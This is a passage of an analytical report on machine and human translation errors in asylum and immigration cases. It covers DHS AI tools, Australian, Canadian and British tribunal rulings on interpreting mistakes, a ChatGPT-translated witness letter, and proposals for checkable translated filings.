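The department's July 2026 update to the inventory lists ICE's "Real-Time Language Translation Services", developed with Microsoft Azure, as in use since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The January version had listed the tool as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, praised the new entry for disclosing the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them. But he objected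 that a high-impact tool used in immigration interviews had been running for a year before the public inventory listed it as in use.

This is probably the tool Just Security wrote about, since the agency and purpose match. If so, the department first decided the tool did not affect rights and later placed it in the category with the strictest safeguards. The later classification is easier to defend because an officer who speaks only English has no other way to know what the person said, even though the translation doesn't decide the case by itself.

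Whether the safeguards work depends partly on the tools' accuracy, which the inventory has often left out. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16 per cent of the tools supplied by contractors came with performance figures. The safeguards also depend on which languages staff know. Becker reports that by August 2025 the department had dropped Spanish training as a requirement for new ICE recruits, so fewer of them may be able to notice when the software mistranslates Spanish.

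Social media vetting has continued with newer tools. DHS AI Explorer's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes a high-impact CBP system that searches public posts for security risks, with an officer verifying what it finds. The department states that the output is not the sole basis for any decision, and it gave a similar assurance about refugees in 2017.

### Language-access rules since 2025

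Executive Order 13166, which President Clinton signed in 2000, required federal agencies to plan for people who did not speak English well. Agencies had to give them meaningful access to their services, according to the Center for American Progress' *Improving Language Access in the U.S. Asylum System*. President Trump revoked the order in March 2025 through Executive Order 14224, which made English the country's official language. Applicants still had to supply certified translations.

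The immigration courts had already withdrawn their own guidance, *Language Access in Immigration Court* (2023). In it, EOIR, the Justice Department office that runs these courts, told judges to provide interpreting in each person's preferred language and to consider access to translators when setting deadlines. In a footnote, EOIR warned that services such as Google Translate were "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or sworn statements, and that judges should not recommend them for court filings. The USCIS manual, by contrast, had recommended such services to officers for reading refugees' posts.

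Acting director Sirce Owen cancelled the guidance on 6 February 2025. In *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02*, Owen (2025) objected mainly that the guidance sent judges to gather facts outside court, for example about the libraries in detention centres, and that it patronised trained professionals. Owen also wrote that the office remained committed to professional interpreting and would keep following the Justice Department's language access plan. About a month later, the president revoked the order that had required agencies to have such plans.

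Owen did not mention Google Translate, so the cancellation removed the warning without disputing it. It also did not allow applicants to file uncertified machine translations. Browning's article still cites the 2023 memo as the courts' guidance, without noting that it no longer applies. Respond Crisis Translation's *Another Attack on Language Justice* criticised the withdrawal for leaving people with even fewer protections.

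### Pressure to proceed in Spanish

The cancelled memo had also told judges not to encourage people to proceed in a language other than their preferred one, even when no interpreter was immediately available. Becker shows how using a non-preferred language can go wrong for speakers of Indigenous languages from Mexico, Central America and South America. The problems she describes arose with human officials and interpreters, not software.

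According to testimony to Congress, a family asked Border Patrol agents for an interview to show that they would be in danger if they had to wait in Mexico. The agents told them to do the interview in Spanish or go back to Mexico without one. The agents reportedly repeated this threat for five hours while the family waited for an interpreter.

The pressure to use Spanish is often less direct. Officials assume that everyone from Guatemala or Mexico speaks it, and people who have suffered discrimination for speaking a Mayan language may go along with that assumption to protect themselves. Some know enough Spanish for the market but not enough to describe persecution. If they agree to a hearing in Spanish, a judge may later doubt their account of being discriminated against for speaking it poorly.

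Even a qualified interpreter may fail to report that an applicant does not understand. During one screening interview in Spanish, a volunteer lawyer suspected that her client did not understand and suggested that the officer ask him what day it was. He answered with something like "my brother". The interpreter had not told anyone that his answers made no sense. In 2022, 99 per cent of people had no lawyer to step in at these screening interviews, according to government data that Becker cites.

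In immigration court data from 2000 to mid-2025, speakers of K'iche', a Mayan language, lost 83 per cent of their asylum cases, compared with 74 per cent for Spanish speakers and 58 per cent for all asylum seekers. But speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, lost only 50 per cent, which Becker links to the many Mam cases in San Francisco's unusually favourable court. Language is therefore only one possible cause of the differences. Becker interviewed ten legal advocates and language professionals, and acknowledges that future research should include officials.

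Translation software could make the same mistake faster. If an officer sets the app to Spanish, it will translate whatever Spanish the person can speak, and the English translation would not show that they normally speak K'iche'.

### The case for the tools

The agencies' strongest argument for machine translation is that human translators are often unavailable. In the 2019 fiscal year, ICE received 47 requests for interpreters of Garifuna, spoken on Central America's Atlantic coast, and met none of them. It met fewer than half of all its requests for Indigenous languages. USCIS reported difficulty finding competent translators for any of Central America's Indigenous languages. A rough translation is far better than none when a detainee needs a doctor.

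USCIS carried out 11,740 social media screenings in the 2018 fiscal year, and each could involve many posts. Getting certified translations of every post, even holiday greetings, would occupy translators who are needed more in asylum interviews. Software can sort the posts quickly, but it may miss a real threat.

These arguments support using software in emergencies and to decide what needs a closer look, but not relying on it for a sworn statement or a post that an officer plans to hold against someone. The 2016 pilot pointed to a workable division of work, in which a fluent speaker examines the few cases where something damaging turns up. The government would then pay for human translation only where a mistake could do the most harm.

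Becker also disputes the extent of the shortage. She cites the researcher Sonya Rao, who found that companies often create "shortages" by refusing to pay market rates, and that many Indigenous-language interpreters are easy to find. The government has hired linguists for some of these languages to record announcements telling Central Americans not to come.

Even accurate translated text would be little help to some of these speakers. Linguists estimate that only 5 to 10 per cent of native K'iche' speakers can read the language, and that only 1 to 5 per cent of native Mam speakers can read theirs. An app for them would have to recognise speech and answer aloud, but there are few recordings in these languages to train it on.

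## Australian and Canadian courts on interpreting errors that reviewers did not notice

The leading Australian and Canadian rulings on mistranslated asylum claims concern errors that human interpreters made during live interviews or hearings. The cases are still a useful baseline for machine translation, because the decision-makers relied on the English and either did not notice that parts of it were wrong or did not think the errors mattered. Recordings also survived, so a second interpreter could compare what the applicant had said with what the decision-maker had heard.

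The judges had to decide whether each refusal was lawful, not whether the applicant was a refugee. Australian courts can set a refusal aside for jurisdictional error, a mistake that takes the decision outside the decision-maker's legal powers.

### Two interviews and a limited review

In *DVO16 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2021), the High Court of Australia decided the appeals of two men known as DVO16 and BNB17. An immigration official had interviewed each man through an interpreter and refused him a protection visa. The Immigration Assessment Authority had then reviewed and upheld both refusals.

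The Authority had to decide for itself whether each man qualified, but it worked almost entirely from the existing file. It could interview an applicant, but it could consider new information only in exceptional circumstances, and the law required it to be "efficient" and "quick". The immigration department gave it the recording of each interview. Officials did not routinely transcribe these recordings, and the department had no duty to check them for translation errors. A reviewer who knew only English could follow only the English half of a recording.

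DVO16 belonged to the Ahwazi Arab minority in Iran and spoke a regional dialect of Arabic, but his interpreter spoke the Arabic of Levantine cities. He had said in his written application that another tribe wanted to harm him after an incident on a bus, and that the Iranian state would not protect him because of his ethnicity.

When the official asked DVO16 what he meant by persecution for his ethnicity, the interpreter put the question in the past tense. DVO16 did not understand the word "persecution" and asked what it meant. The interpreter told the official only that DVO16 didn't know the meaning of "it", even in Arabic. The official took "it" to mean "ethnicity" and replied that he obviously did not fear something if he didn't know what it was. She then suggested starting again, but the interpreter never told him this.

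The Authority noted that DVO16 had been unable to explain this part of his claim and had not said in the interview that he feared the Iranian authorities because of his ethnicity. It still considered the ethnic claim, using his written application and published information about Iran, and found no real chance of serious harm. Nobody had told it about the interpreting errors, which an expert later identified for the court case.

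BNB17 was a Tamil from Sri Lanka who said the authorities suspected him of links with the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army. In his interview, he said for the first time that police investigators had sexually tortured him in 2009 and that local police had beaten him after he went home in 2010. The official asked several times what he meant by "beaten". BNB17 kept explaining why the police beat him, and the interpreter left out or blurred much of what he said, including the word "tortured". When the official asked why he had not previously mentioned being harmed from 2009 onwards, the interpreter asked him about the period before 2009.

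His lawyer checked parts of the recording with another Tamil interpreter and sent the official three examples of errors. The official did not find her concerns "credible" and pointed out that the interpreter was accredited. She raised the errors again with the Authority and asked it to interview BNB17 if it doubted him. It declined and rejected both new claims, partly because it found his answers "vague" and "evasive" and partly because he had raised the claims late.

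### Why both appeals failed

In joint reasons, four of the five judges held that interpreting errors in the recording could invalidate the Authority's review in only two ways.

The Authority might act unreasonably, for example by making findings against the applicant without interviewing him when it knows of serious interpreting errors. Whether it acted unreasonably depends on what it knew at the time. Alternatively, the errors might prevent it from understanding, and therefore considering, the substance of a claim that the applicant had made in his own language. The Authority would then have failed to carry out the review the law required, even if it did not know about the errors.

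DVO16 could not show that the Authority had acted unreasonably, because it did not know about the errors. The Authority had also understood and considered both of his claims, and the official had later asked him several open questions about anything else he feared.

BNB17 had warned the Authority about interpreting errors, but the judges did not think his lawyer's three examples were serious enough to require a new interview. The full transcript came later, so the judges could not use it to decide what the Authority should have known. They could use it to decide whether the Authority had understood his claims, but it showed that the official had repeated the important questions and that the interpreter had eventually translated them correctly. The court dismissed both appeals.

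This outcome puts a heavy burden on applicants to find errors early. BNB17's lawyer warned the Authority within four weeks of the refusal, but she had checked only part of the recording, and the evidence that might have strengthened her warning did not yet exist.

Justice Edelman agreed with the result but was more critical of the Authority. He warned that even small interpreting errors can make a witness seem vague, and that reviewers should be extremely cautious about judging a person's manner from an interpreted recording. He said that if the Authority seriously doubted an important passage, it should usually get a fresh interpretation of those few minutes. He also said that "The interpretation is not the 'evidence'", because the evidence is what the applicant said. But he held that a mistaken finding of vagueness would not have been a jurisdictional error.

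### What made an error material

Applicants had a stronger legal right before Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had to invite them to a hearing to give evidence and present arguments. Courts have long held that this invitation means little without adequate interpreting. In *AWN17 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), Justice Derrington of the Federal Court of Australia found that the tribunal had failed to give a Bangladeshi man a genuine hearing.

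The man said that neighbours had attacked him in a dispute over land his father had promised to an orphanage. A second interpreter listened to the recording and compared his Bangla with the English the tribunal had heard.

| What he said in Bangla | What the tribunal heard | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| His father never transferred the land because he was busy and ill, and then died suddenly | His father was very busy | The explanation was implausible |
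| He was finding out whether he could register the land without a survey | He had not understood the question | His account of going to register unsurveyed land was highly unlikely |
| He needed two or three days in Europe to get his bearings and was due back in Qatar | He took two or three days to "hop around" France and Switzerland | He had no good reason for not seeking asylum there |
| His community practised its religion | He loved to preach his religion | He would not really preach if he returned |

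The tribunal member decided that the applicant was "not a witness of truth". She wrote that she had observed him at length and was satisfied that he could follow the hearing. Derrington held that the member "did not know" how badly the interpreting had affected her observations.

An applicant also has to prove that the failure was material, that is, that the decision could realistically have been different without it. Derrington thought this fairly easy to show when a tribunal disbelieves someone because of several mistranslated answers. The tribunal member had not explained how much weight she gave to each point, so Derrington could not separate the unreliable findings from the sound ones. The government argued that she might have disbelieved the man anyway. Derrington accepted that this was quite possible but said it was not the test. He added that a single error among many valid reasons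 for disbelief would probably not be material.

The judge quashed the decision and ordered a new hearing before a different member. A lower court had looked at about seventeen of the same errors and found none of them material, so judges can disagree about materiality even when they have the same transcript.

In *DIU19 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed an appeal involving an interpreter's omission. The applicant, a former Albanian citizen who had become an Italian citizen, said that political opponents in Albania had criminal contacts who could find him in Italy. The tribunal asked him about an apparent contradiction over whether he owned property in Italy and told him he could ask for an adjournment, but the Albanian interpreter did not translate the offer.

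Justice O'Sullivan said that the test for materiality was whether the decision "could, not would" have been different, and quoted an earlier High Court judgment that the threshold was not onerous. The missed offer still did not meet that test. The interpreter later translated an offer of more time, which the man refused, and the tribunal then accepted his account of what he owned. The tribunal had also understood the "gist" of his case, and it refused the family protection mainly because it thought the danger in Italy was speculative.

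The two outcomes differed largely because of how the tribunals used the mistranslated answers. In the Bangladeshi case, the tribunal repeated the wrong English in its reasons and held it against the man. The Albanian man's lawyer argued that constant confusion had damaged the man's evidence as a whole, which was harder to prove. O'Sullivan rejected this argument, partly because the lower court had noted that the family's migration adviser attended the hearing and raised no concern. The adviser's silence would be good evidence of adequate interpreting if she understood Albanian, but the judgment does not record whether she did.

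### The Canadian rule on early objections

Canada's constitution includes the right to an interpreter. The Supreme Court held in *Tran*, a 1994 criminal case, that interpreting must be continuous, precise, competent, impartial and contemporaneous. The Federal Court of Appeal applied the same standard to refugee hearings in *Mohammadian v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2001).

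The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Common Natural Justice Issues at the Refugee Appeal Division* explains these terms for the officials who hear refugee appeals. Continuous interpreting has no gaps, and precise interpreting is as close as possible to the original, word for word and idea for idea. Interpreters must take an oath before they start. The standard requires only that the person could tell their story and be understood, not that the interpreting was perfect.

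Canadian applicants have less to prove than Australian ones because they do not have to show that an error led to a key finding against them. They do need specific examples of serious errors that affected their ability to present their case or answer questions. Translating "evidence" as "proof" would not be enough, according to *Interpreters and Translations*, a summary of the case law by the law firm Meurrens Law.

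Asylum claimants can lose the right to complain about an interpreter by waiting too long. Soliman Mohammadian, an Iranian Kurd, had three sittings before Canada's refugee tribunal, which rescheduled his hearing after the first because he and the interpreter had trouble communicating. He had a lawyer at the third sitting but raised no objection there, and complained about that sitting's interpreter only when he went to court. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled that this was too late. He had known since the first sitting that he was entitled to a competent interpreter, and if a claimant says nothing, the tribunal has "no way of knowing" that anything is wrong. The judges were also concerned about delay in a system that had received 31,000 new claims in a recent year.

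The rule applies only where it is reasonable to expect an objection, such as when an applicant has trouble understanding the interpreter and so can usually tell that there is a problem. The Bangladeshi man in the Australian case had clearly mentioned his father's illness in Bangla, but without good English he could not have known that the interpreter left it out. The Afghan woman whose "I" became "we" had the same difficulty with her written statement.

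A lawyer may be no better able to notice interpreting errors. Meurrens Law quotes a judge who referred to the "total dependency of counsel on the translation" when he excused an applicant for not doing more. The applicant's daughter had tried to object, but the tribunal member told her to be quiet. In another case, the court gave very little weight to a member's assurance that the interpreting was adequate, because the member did not speak the language.

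The rule has an exception for errors discovered later. In *Djalabi* (2007), the Federal Court held that an applicant can still complain if the recording reveals serious interpreting errors, even if nobody objected at the hearing. This makes the rule fairer to people who could not have known about the errors, but only if a recording exists and they can find someone to check it.

Courts are less sympathetic to applicants who had some warning of interpreting problems. In *Aldarwish*, a woman said at her second sitting that she hoped to be "more lucky this time with the interpreter". The appeal tribunal decided that this remark should have prompted her or her lawyer to question the interpreting from the first sitting, and the Federal Court found its reasoning reasonable.

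### A letter rejected for its grammar

Decision-makers can also read too much into poor English. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court criticizes refugee division’s finding that Ethiopian lawyer’s letter is fraudulent*, reports the case of Adem, an Ethiopian man who said the police had come looking for him after he left Ethiopia and had arrested his brother instead. An Ethiopian lawyer confirmed in a letter that he represented the brother, who was in prison.

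The lawyer had written the letter in English, which was not his first language, and the refugee tribunal decided that his grammatical mistakes showed it was forged. The tribunal also found other documents fraudulent and called the claim "manifestly unfounded". That finding took away Adem's right to appeal within the refugee system and his automatic protection from removal while he went to court.

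Justice Sadrehashemi called the reasoning about the letter "a big leap to make" and ordered a new decision by a different member. A lawyer working in a second language could easily make such mistakes, and the tribunal had ignored the parts of the letter that supported Adem's account.

No interpreter or software had caused the mistakes in the lawyer's letter, but the tribunal's reasoning would be just as unreliable for a translated document. If the lawyer had put the letter through ChatGPT, as someone did with a witness letter in a British asylum appeal, the grammar would probably have been correct, but the letter would have been no better as proof of the facts. Clumsy English is weak evidence of fraud, though it may be a reason to ask for the original or contact the writer.

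### What British tribunal decisions show

In Britain, the Upper Tribunal can set aside a first appeal decision for a material error of law, meaning one that "materially" alters the outcome. Examples include an unfair procedure, overlooking important evidence, or a factual mistake that makes the decision unfair. *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* (Durdiyeva, 2026), a report written for the legal charity Public Law Project, examined how this test applies to language problems.

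She randomly sampled 271 of the 4,080 Upper Tribunal decisions issued between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and sorted their contents by theme. She also observed six hearings and interviewed three lawyers, three interpreters and an intermediary (someone who helps vulnerable people communicate in court). She did not interview applicants, judges or Home Office staff, or read the case files behind the decisions. She describes patterns and does not calculate an error rate. Her sample could not include errors that nobody had discovered, or cases that never reached the Upper Tribunal.

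Some Upper Tribunal judges recognised that applicants can know little about the English version of their words. In one case, the first judge relied on a man's statement that he was happy with the interpreter, despite accepting that he was illiterate and spoke no English. The Upper Tribunal judge found this a mistake, since the man could hardly have known whether the English was accurate. In another case, a judge refused to hold an applicant responsible for an error by a translation company his own lawyers had hired.

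Other applicants had less success. One judge accepted that a difference in dialect might have caused misunderstandings but thought this alone would not make a strong case for a new hearing. In another appeal, the judge ruled that the applicant could not later complain of unfairness because his lawyer had not asked him at the hearing about discrepancies that might have come from interpreting. A young man in a dispute about his age said the interpreter had not understood his Sudanese Arabic. He had signed a form confirming that he understood the interpreter, but said he had not known he could complain. The judge decided that his complaints lacked substance.

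The interpreters told Durdiyeva that judges often ask them to give only the gist of what someone has said. One said she had attended many hearings where the court's interpreter did not speak the right language and the applicant said nothing.

Durdiyeva recommends that judges check understanding throughout a hearing, for example by asking applicants to explain a question in their own words, and that they make clear that complaining about the interpreter will not count against anyone. Asking BNB17 to restate the question might have exposed the confusion over "before 2009" in that interview. It would not have recovered the mention of the father's illness in the Bangladeshi case, because the applicant understood the question but the interpreter did not convey part of his answer.

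### Applying the rules to software

The materiality test should apply to software errors with little change, because it concerns the effect of an error, not who made it. If a translation app had left out the father's illness, a court could still ask whether the decision might realistically have been different.

Some applicants might not get as far as that test. If the Australian Authority had reviewed the Afghan woman's case, it would probably have understood what she feared but disbelieved her because the "we" in her written statement contradicted her interview. Under the High Court's approach, damage to her credibility might not be enough to invalidate the review. Before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the error would look more like those in the Bangladeshi case, since the decision rested on the discrepancy. But the error was in a written statement, not in the hearing that the tribunal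 had to provide, so she would have had to argue that the same principle covered both.

The High Court's rule on reasonableness would also give limited protection. BNB17's lawyer identified three specific errors and still lost. A general warning that software makes mistakes would therefore probably not oblige a reviewer to order a new translation, and the reviewer would not get even that warning if the file did not mention software.

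Courts tolerate imperfect interpreting partly because people can correct it as they go. At one point, BNB17's interpreter told the official that the man was explaining why the police beat him, when the official had asked what they did. The official asked again more precisely. Software that translates a written statement normally does so without such an exchange, so there may be no second answer to correct the first.

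In its 2021 judgment, the High Court of Australia rejected the old idea of the interpreter as a "translating machine", because interpreting requires judgement and knowledge of both cultures. Courts could still accept machine output that conveys the substance of what someone said, but they would have less reason to presume that it does. The official in BNB17's case made that presumption about an interpreter's work, relying on the interpreter's accreditation.

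The Canadian rule on early objections is the least suited to translation software. An applicant may not know that an official used an app, and the app gives no sign when it mistranslates. The exception for errors found in a recording would be more useful, as long as courts extended it to written originals and held that the first opportunity to object came only after someone who knew both languages had checked the translation.

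Translation software ordinarily keeps no record of why it chose one word over another, and nobody can question it as a witness. Running the text through the same service again may not reproduce the translation, because the company may have changed the system. In all four Australian appeals, however, the applicants proved the errors with a recording and a second interpreter, without calling the original interpreter to explain. The same method would work for software if the file kept both the applicant's original words and the exact English output. If the original words were lost, a court could at least ask a human interpreter what they remembered, which it could not do with software.

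## A witness letter translated by ChatGPT in a British asylum appeal

On 5 October 2026, a British judge decided an asylum appeal in which ChatGPT had translated part of the evidence. A witness known as YR said that he had written a letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it into English and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge learned this only because the text still contained a sentence written by the chatbot. The Afghan woman's statement had come with no account of how it was translated.

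### The judge's questions

In *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an Egyptian case, a man known as AA appealed against the Home Office's refusal to protect him. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears first appeals, decided the case. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Lee (2026) quotes the passages in which Judge CJ Williams dealt with the witness letter.

YR said he had known AA in Egypt and taken part in political activities with him. In his letter, YR certified that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that Egypt has banned since 2013, and called him one of its "distinguished" members.

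Williams first asked how YR had prepared the letter. YR said that someone had helped him write it and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a sentence at the end that began "If you would like it adapted to a formal affidavit format" and went on to offer "notarization language" or "more neutral wording". Williams thought it looked like a chatbot's invitation to continue the conversation.

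Williams asked directly whether YR had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to draft the letter. YR now said he had written it himself in Arabic, ChatGPT had translated it, and his daughter had checked that the meaning was the same. This differs from his earlier answer on who helped and who translated. The difference may be innocent, since YR could have thought of his daughter's checking as the translation. But small differences often damage credibility in asylum cases, and a line in the letter naming ChatGPT would have avoided this one.

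The judge said it was "unfortunate" that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter for AA, had to notice the sentence. The judge also thought it unfortunate that YR, who was due to give evidence in person, had not produced a witness statement with a statement of truth, which is a signed declaration that the contents are true. If YR needed the help, the rule about reading an English statement back to someone who does not understand English would also have applied to a formal statement.

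The Home Office's representative, Mr Lack, objected that YR's evidence went further than AA's own account of his involvement. He did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of the AI translation, since a person had also been involved. Williams therefore had no dispute about machine translation to resolve, and the result of the appeal is not a ruling on it. First-tier decisions also do not bind other judges.

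Yet Lack's objection may have depended on the translation. YR may have written *mutamayyiz*, which can mean "distinguished" but which Arabic speakers also use for an outstanding student, without implying rank. An English reader might take "distinguished member" to mean a senior figure and then wonder why AA had described a smaller role. This is a guess, but an Arabic speaker could quickly check it against the original letter.

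### What the leftover sentence could not settle

The sentence offering further help was strong evidence that someone had used a chatbot, but it didn't show how good the translation was, because ChatGPT can add such an offer to an accurate translation or a poor one. If YR had deleted the sentence, the judge would have read the same translation with no reason to ask about it.

Williams also could not tell from the sentence what YR had asked ChatGPT to do. ChatGPT could offer affidavit format or more neutral wording at least as plausibly after a request to draft a letter as after a request to translate one. A general language model can translate, polish and compose in a single reply, and a user who asks for "a letter for the court in English" may get all three. The Arabic text would help show whether the claims were YR's own, and the saved conversation would show his instructions.

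The difference between translating and composing matters because immigration judges are worried about invented evidence. *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports on guidance that the Upper Tribunal issued after seeing false bank statements, birth certificates and emails. The guidance came from appeals under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers European citizens in Britain and their relatives, not from asylum appeals. The tribunal said that suspected AI use is not "by itself an indication of fraud", and that proper use could really help people without lawyers. If YR's second account was right, his use of ChatGPT was probably acceptable.

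### How good was the daughter's check?

YR's daughter met more of the conditions for effective review than anyone in the American cases did before the papers were filed. She had the Arabic original and could presumably read both languages. She could ask her father what he meant, which a professional translator working from a file often cannot do, and have him correct the English before it went to the solicitors.

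It is not known how much time she spent checking. The leftover sentence gives reason to doubt that she was thorough, because it had no counterpart in the Arabic and anyone comparing the full texts line by line should have noticed it. She may have checked an earlier version, or looked only for mistakes in what her father had written. Someone reading for general meaning would probably catch a reversed accusation or a wrong name, but could easily accept "distinguished" in place of a milder word.

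The tribunal also heard about the check from her father, who had an interest in defending his letter. A relative can be competent to check a translation, and American immigration rules would let a bilingual friend certify one. But a signed note describing her languages and what she had compared would have given the Home Office something to question.

The solicitors' mistake was simpler, because the stray sentence was in English and they only had to read to the end of the letter. They should have noticed it, asked YR for the Arabic original and had somebody independent check the translation. Merely deleting the sentence would have made matters worse by removing the only visible trace of the software.

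### A recorded traffic stop in Kansas

In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether a driver had really agreed to a car search. The case shows how a court can test a machine translation when it has better records. It is only a partial parallel to the asylum appeal, since it was a criminal case and the software translated a police officer's questions.

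State trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora at about three in the morning. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and the driver read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting testified that he could not verify the translations but felt that the answers were "appropriate". He typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", took the reply as permission, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

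The patrol car's camera had recorded the encounter. One professional interpreter, Johana Garcia, transcribed the audio and translated the Spanish parts. Another, Sara Gardner, reviewed the audio and video and counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point, he seemed to repeat a garbled question about whether he had "a driver for the license".

Google translated "Can I search the car" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* The verb *buscar* means to look for something, so the question sounds as if the car is missing. Back-translation would have hidden the *mi jefe* error, but it exposed this one because the software turned the Spanish into "Can I find the car".

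A second interpreter also helped with the human translation. Just before the supposed consent, Cruz-Zamora said *¿Cómo?*, which Garcia had translated as "How?" Gardner pointed out that it can also mean "What?", which makes his confusion clearer. Typing can then be heard on the recording, followed by his answer, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes."

Nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed or what Google Translate displayed, so the judge, Carlos Murguia, could not be sure which question Cruz-Zamora was answering. The government had to prove that Cruz-Zamora's consent was unequivocal, specific and freely given, and Murguia found that it had not done so.

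The government also argued that the trooper had relied on Google Translate in good faith, which can sometimes make evidence from an unlawful search admissible. It pointed out that someone who knows no Spanish can never tell if a translation is accurate, whether it comes from software or a live interpreter. This is a serious argument that an asylum officer could also make. Murguia answered that using the software to ask a driver's name or destination might be reasonable, but relying on it for consent to an otherwise illegal search was not, especially as Wolting accepted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. The judge excluded the drugs from evidence.

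A Texas court had reached the opposite result in 2017 over almost the same Spanish phrase. In that case, the officer had also asked in English and pointed at the car, and the driver had opened the boot himself. This was evidence that he had understood, even if the Spanish was poor. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, an interpreter's blog post (rpstranslations, 2026), reports that Pennsylvania's Superior Court sided with the driver in 2021 in another case involving a search and Google Translate. That trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them.

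Part of the expert evidence in Kansas is now out of date. Both interpreters said Google Translate was suitable only for literal translation, but a current language model can use the surrounding text and might choose a better verb than *buscar*. Better software still would not have solved the problem of the missing record.

In Kansas, the interpreters could judge the translation partly by the driver's confused replies. A court reading a translated letter has no such replies to examine, so the only direct test is to compare the Arabic with the English.

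Uncertainty about a translation helps the Home Office in an asylum appeal, because the applicant has to establish the claim. In the Kansas case, the federal government had to prove consent, so gaps in the record helped the defendant. Excluding the drugs penalised the police who had chosen the software, but excluding YR's letter would have penalised AA for a choice his witness had made.

### A translation app in the applicant's story

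Software can also affect an asylum case when it is part of the events the applicant describes. In the Upper Tribunal's *MK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a Lebanese man said he was a soldier when a woman in the United States, who told him she was Israeli, began messaging him on Telegram. She wrote in Hebrew and he replied in Arabic, each translating the other's messages. He said an army major discovered the messages and he fled because he feared a trial for treason.

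The first judge found it "not plausible" that the two would write in Hebrew and Arabic when both spoke at least some English. Deputy Judge Paul Lewis, who heard the further appeal in March 2026, decided that she had not addressed the man's explanation that he used a translation app. People who share only a little English may well find it easier to write in their own languages and use software to translate. A judge who overlooks this can disbelieve a true account even if the app translated every message correctly.

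Lewis still dismissed the appeal because he did not think the error was material. He found no error in the first judge's eight other groups of reasons for disbelieving the man, which included how little the man knew about the woman and his failure to try to recover the messages.

The man had also relied on a copy of a Lebanese arrest warrant that a lawyer had sent him over WhatsApp. At the hearing, the judge asked about a name in the English version and was told, "The English is wrong, but Arabic is correct." She later found the translations unsafe to rely on, and Lewis upheld her overall assessment of the warrant, partly because the original was missing. The decision does not identify who or what translated the warrant.

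A translator can check the English version of the warrant against a WhatsApp copy of the Arabic, but without the original, the copy may not be enough to prove that the warrant is genuine. YR's Arabic letter would similarly let a translator check ChatGPT's English version, but it wouldn't prove that his claims were true.

### What a checkable filing would contain

The civil courts of England and Wales have begun to consider rules for machine-translated evidence. The Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), open for consultation from February to April 2026, raised the idea of allowing publicly available machine translation of witness statements if the filing names the tool. The other parties could then check the translation. This rule would have addressed the most obvious omission in YR's letter, but it would be a weak safeguard if the other side checked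 the translation only with similar software, which might make the same mistake.

The council also proposed that people preparing certain witness statements should declare that they had not used AI to generate the content, including by strengthening, diluting or rephrasing what the witness said. This rule is difficult to apply to a translation, because translating always means choosing new words. A chatbot that turns "active member" into "distinguished member" has strengthened the evidence, even if the user asked only for a translation. After the consultation, the council decided to keep exploring "proportionate transparency" about AI in witness statements for trial, but not in other documents, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*. These proposals do not apply to asylum appeals.

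The council also asked whether a court needs to enquire further once a translator has signed a statement of accuracy. A signature gives the court someone to hold responsible, but the translator may have used AI without telling the client. The law firm Clarkslegal says in *AI vs Home Office approved translations* that this may now be normal practice. It also argues that AI translates many routine immigration documents more consistently than inexperienced human translators. If so, courts that asked only about software would miss some of the worst translations. It would be better to ask who compared each translation with the original, and how.

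For certain documents, the visa rules already require applicants to supply both the original-language version and a full translation that the decision-maker can independently verify, as the Home Office minister Mike Tapp told Parliament in March (Tapp (2026), in *Visas*). This requirement is useful, but a tribunal would need somewhat more for a machine-translated witness letter in an asylum appeal.

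| In the file | What the tribunal could check with it |
|---|---|
| The original text, or a recording if the witness dictated it | Whether the English matches the witness's words |
| The name of the tool, the date and, for a chatbot, the whole conversation | Whether anyone asked for more than a translation |
| The unedited output and the final English | What a person corrected or added afterwards |
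| A signed note from whoever compared the texts, giving their languages and any connection to the witness | Whether that person was competent, and whom to question |
| A statement of truth that refers to the original text | Which words the witness is vouching for |

Most of this would take little effort. YR could have saved the conversation and attached his Arabic letter, and his daughter could have written a short note. The tribunal already uses signed confirmations to address another AI problem, lawyers citing cases that do not exist. Under a change described in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, lawyers who apply for judicial review there must confirm that each authority they cite exists and supports their argument. A solicitor could similarly confirm that someone who reads both languages has compared a translation with its original.

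Disclosing the use of a translation app carries a risk for applicants. In the two Canadian cases described earlier, decision-makers treated a couple's use of translation tools as a reason to doubt their relationship. Applicants may hide their use of an app if they expect judges to react the same way. The Upper Tribunal's statement that AI use is not in itself a sign of fraud should help, but only if judges also apply it to people who admit using AI to translate.

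The Home Office would need the file early enough to find an Arabic reader. In the Settlement Scheme appeals that Rose describes, judges often allowed appeals without knowing that the Home Office had never received the evidence. Even with the full file, a judge who reads no Arabic cannot check the translation without help. But a disagreement will often be about only a few words, and the hearing may already have an interpreter who can read them. In AA's case, Williams could have asked for a fresh translation of the sentence that called him "distinguished".

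## The British Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews

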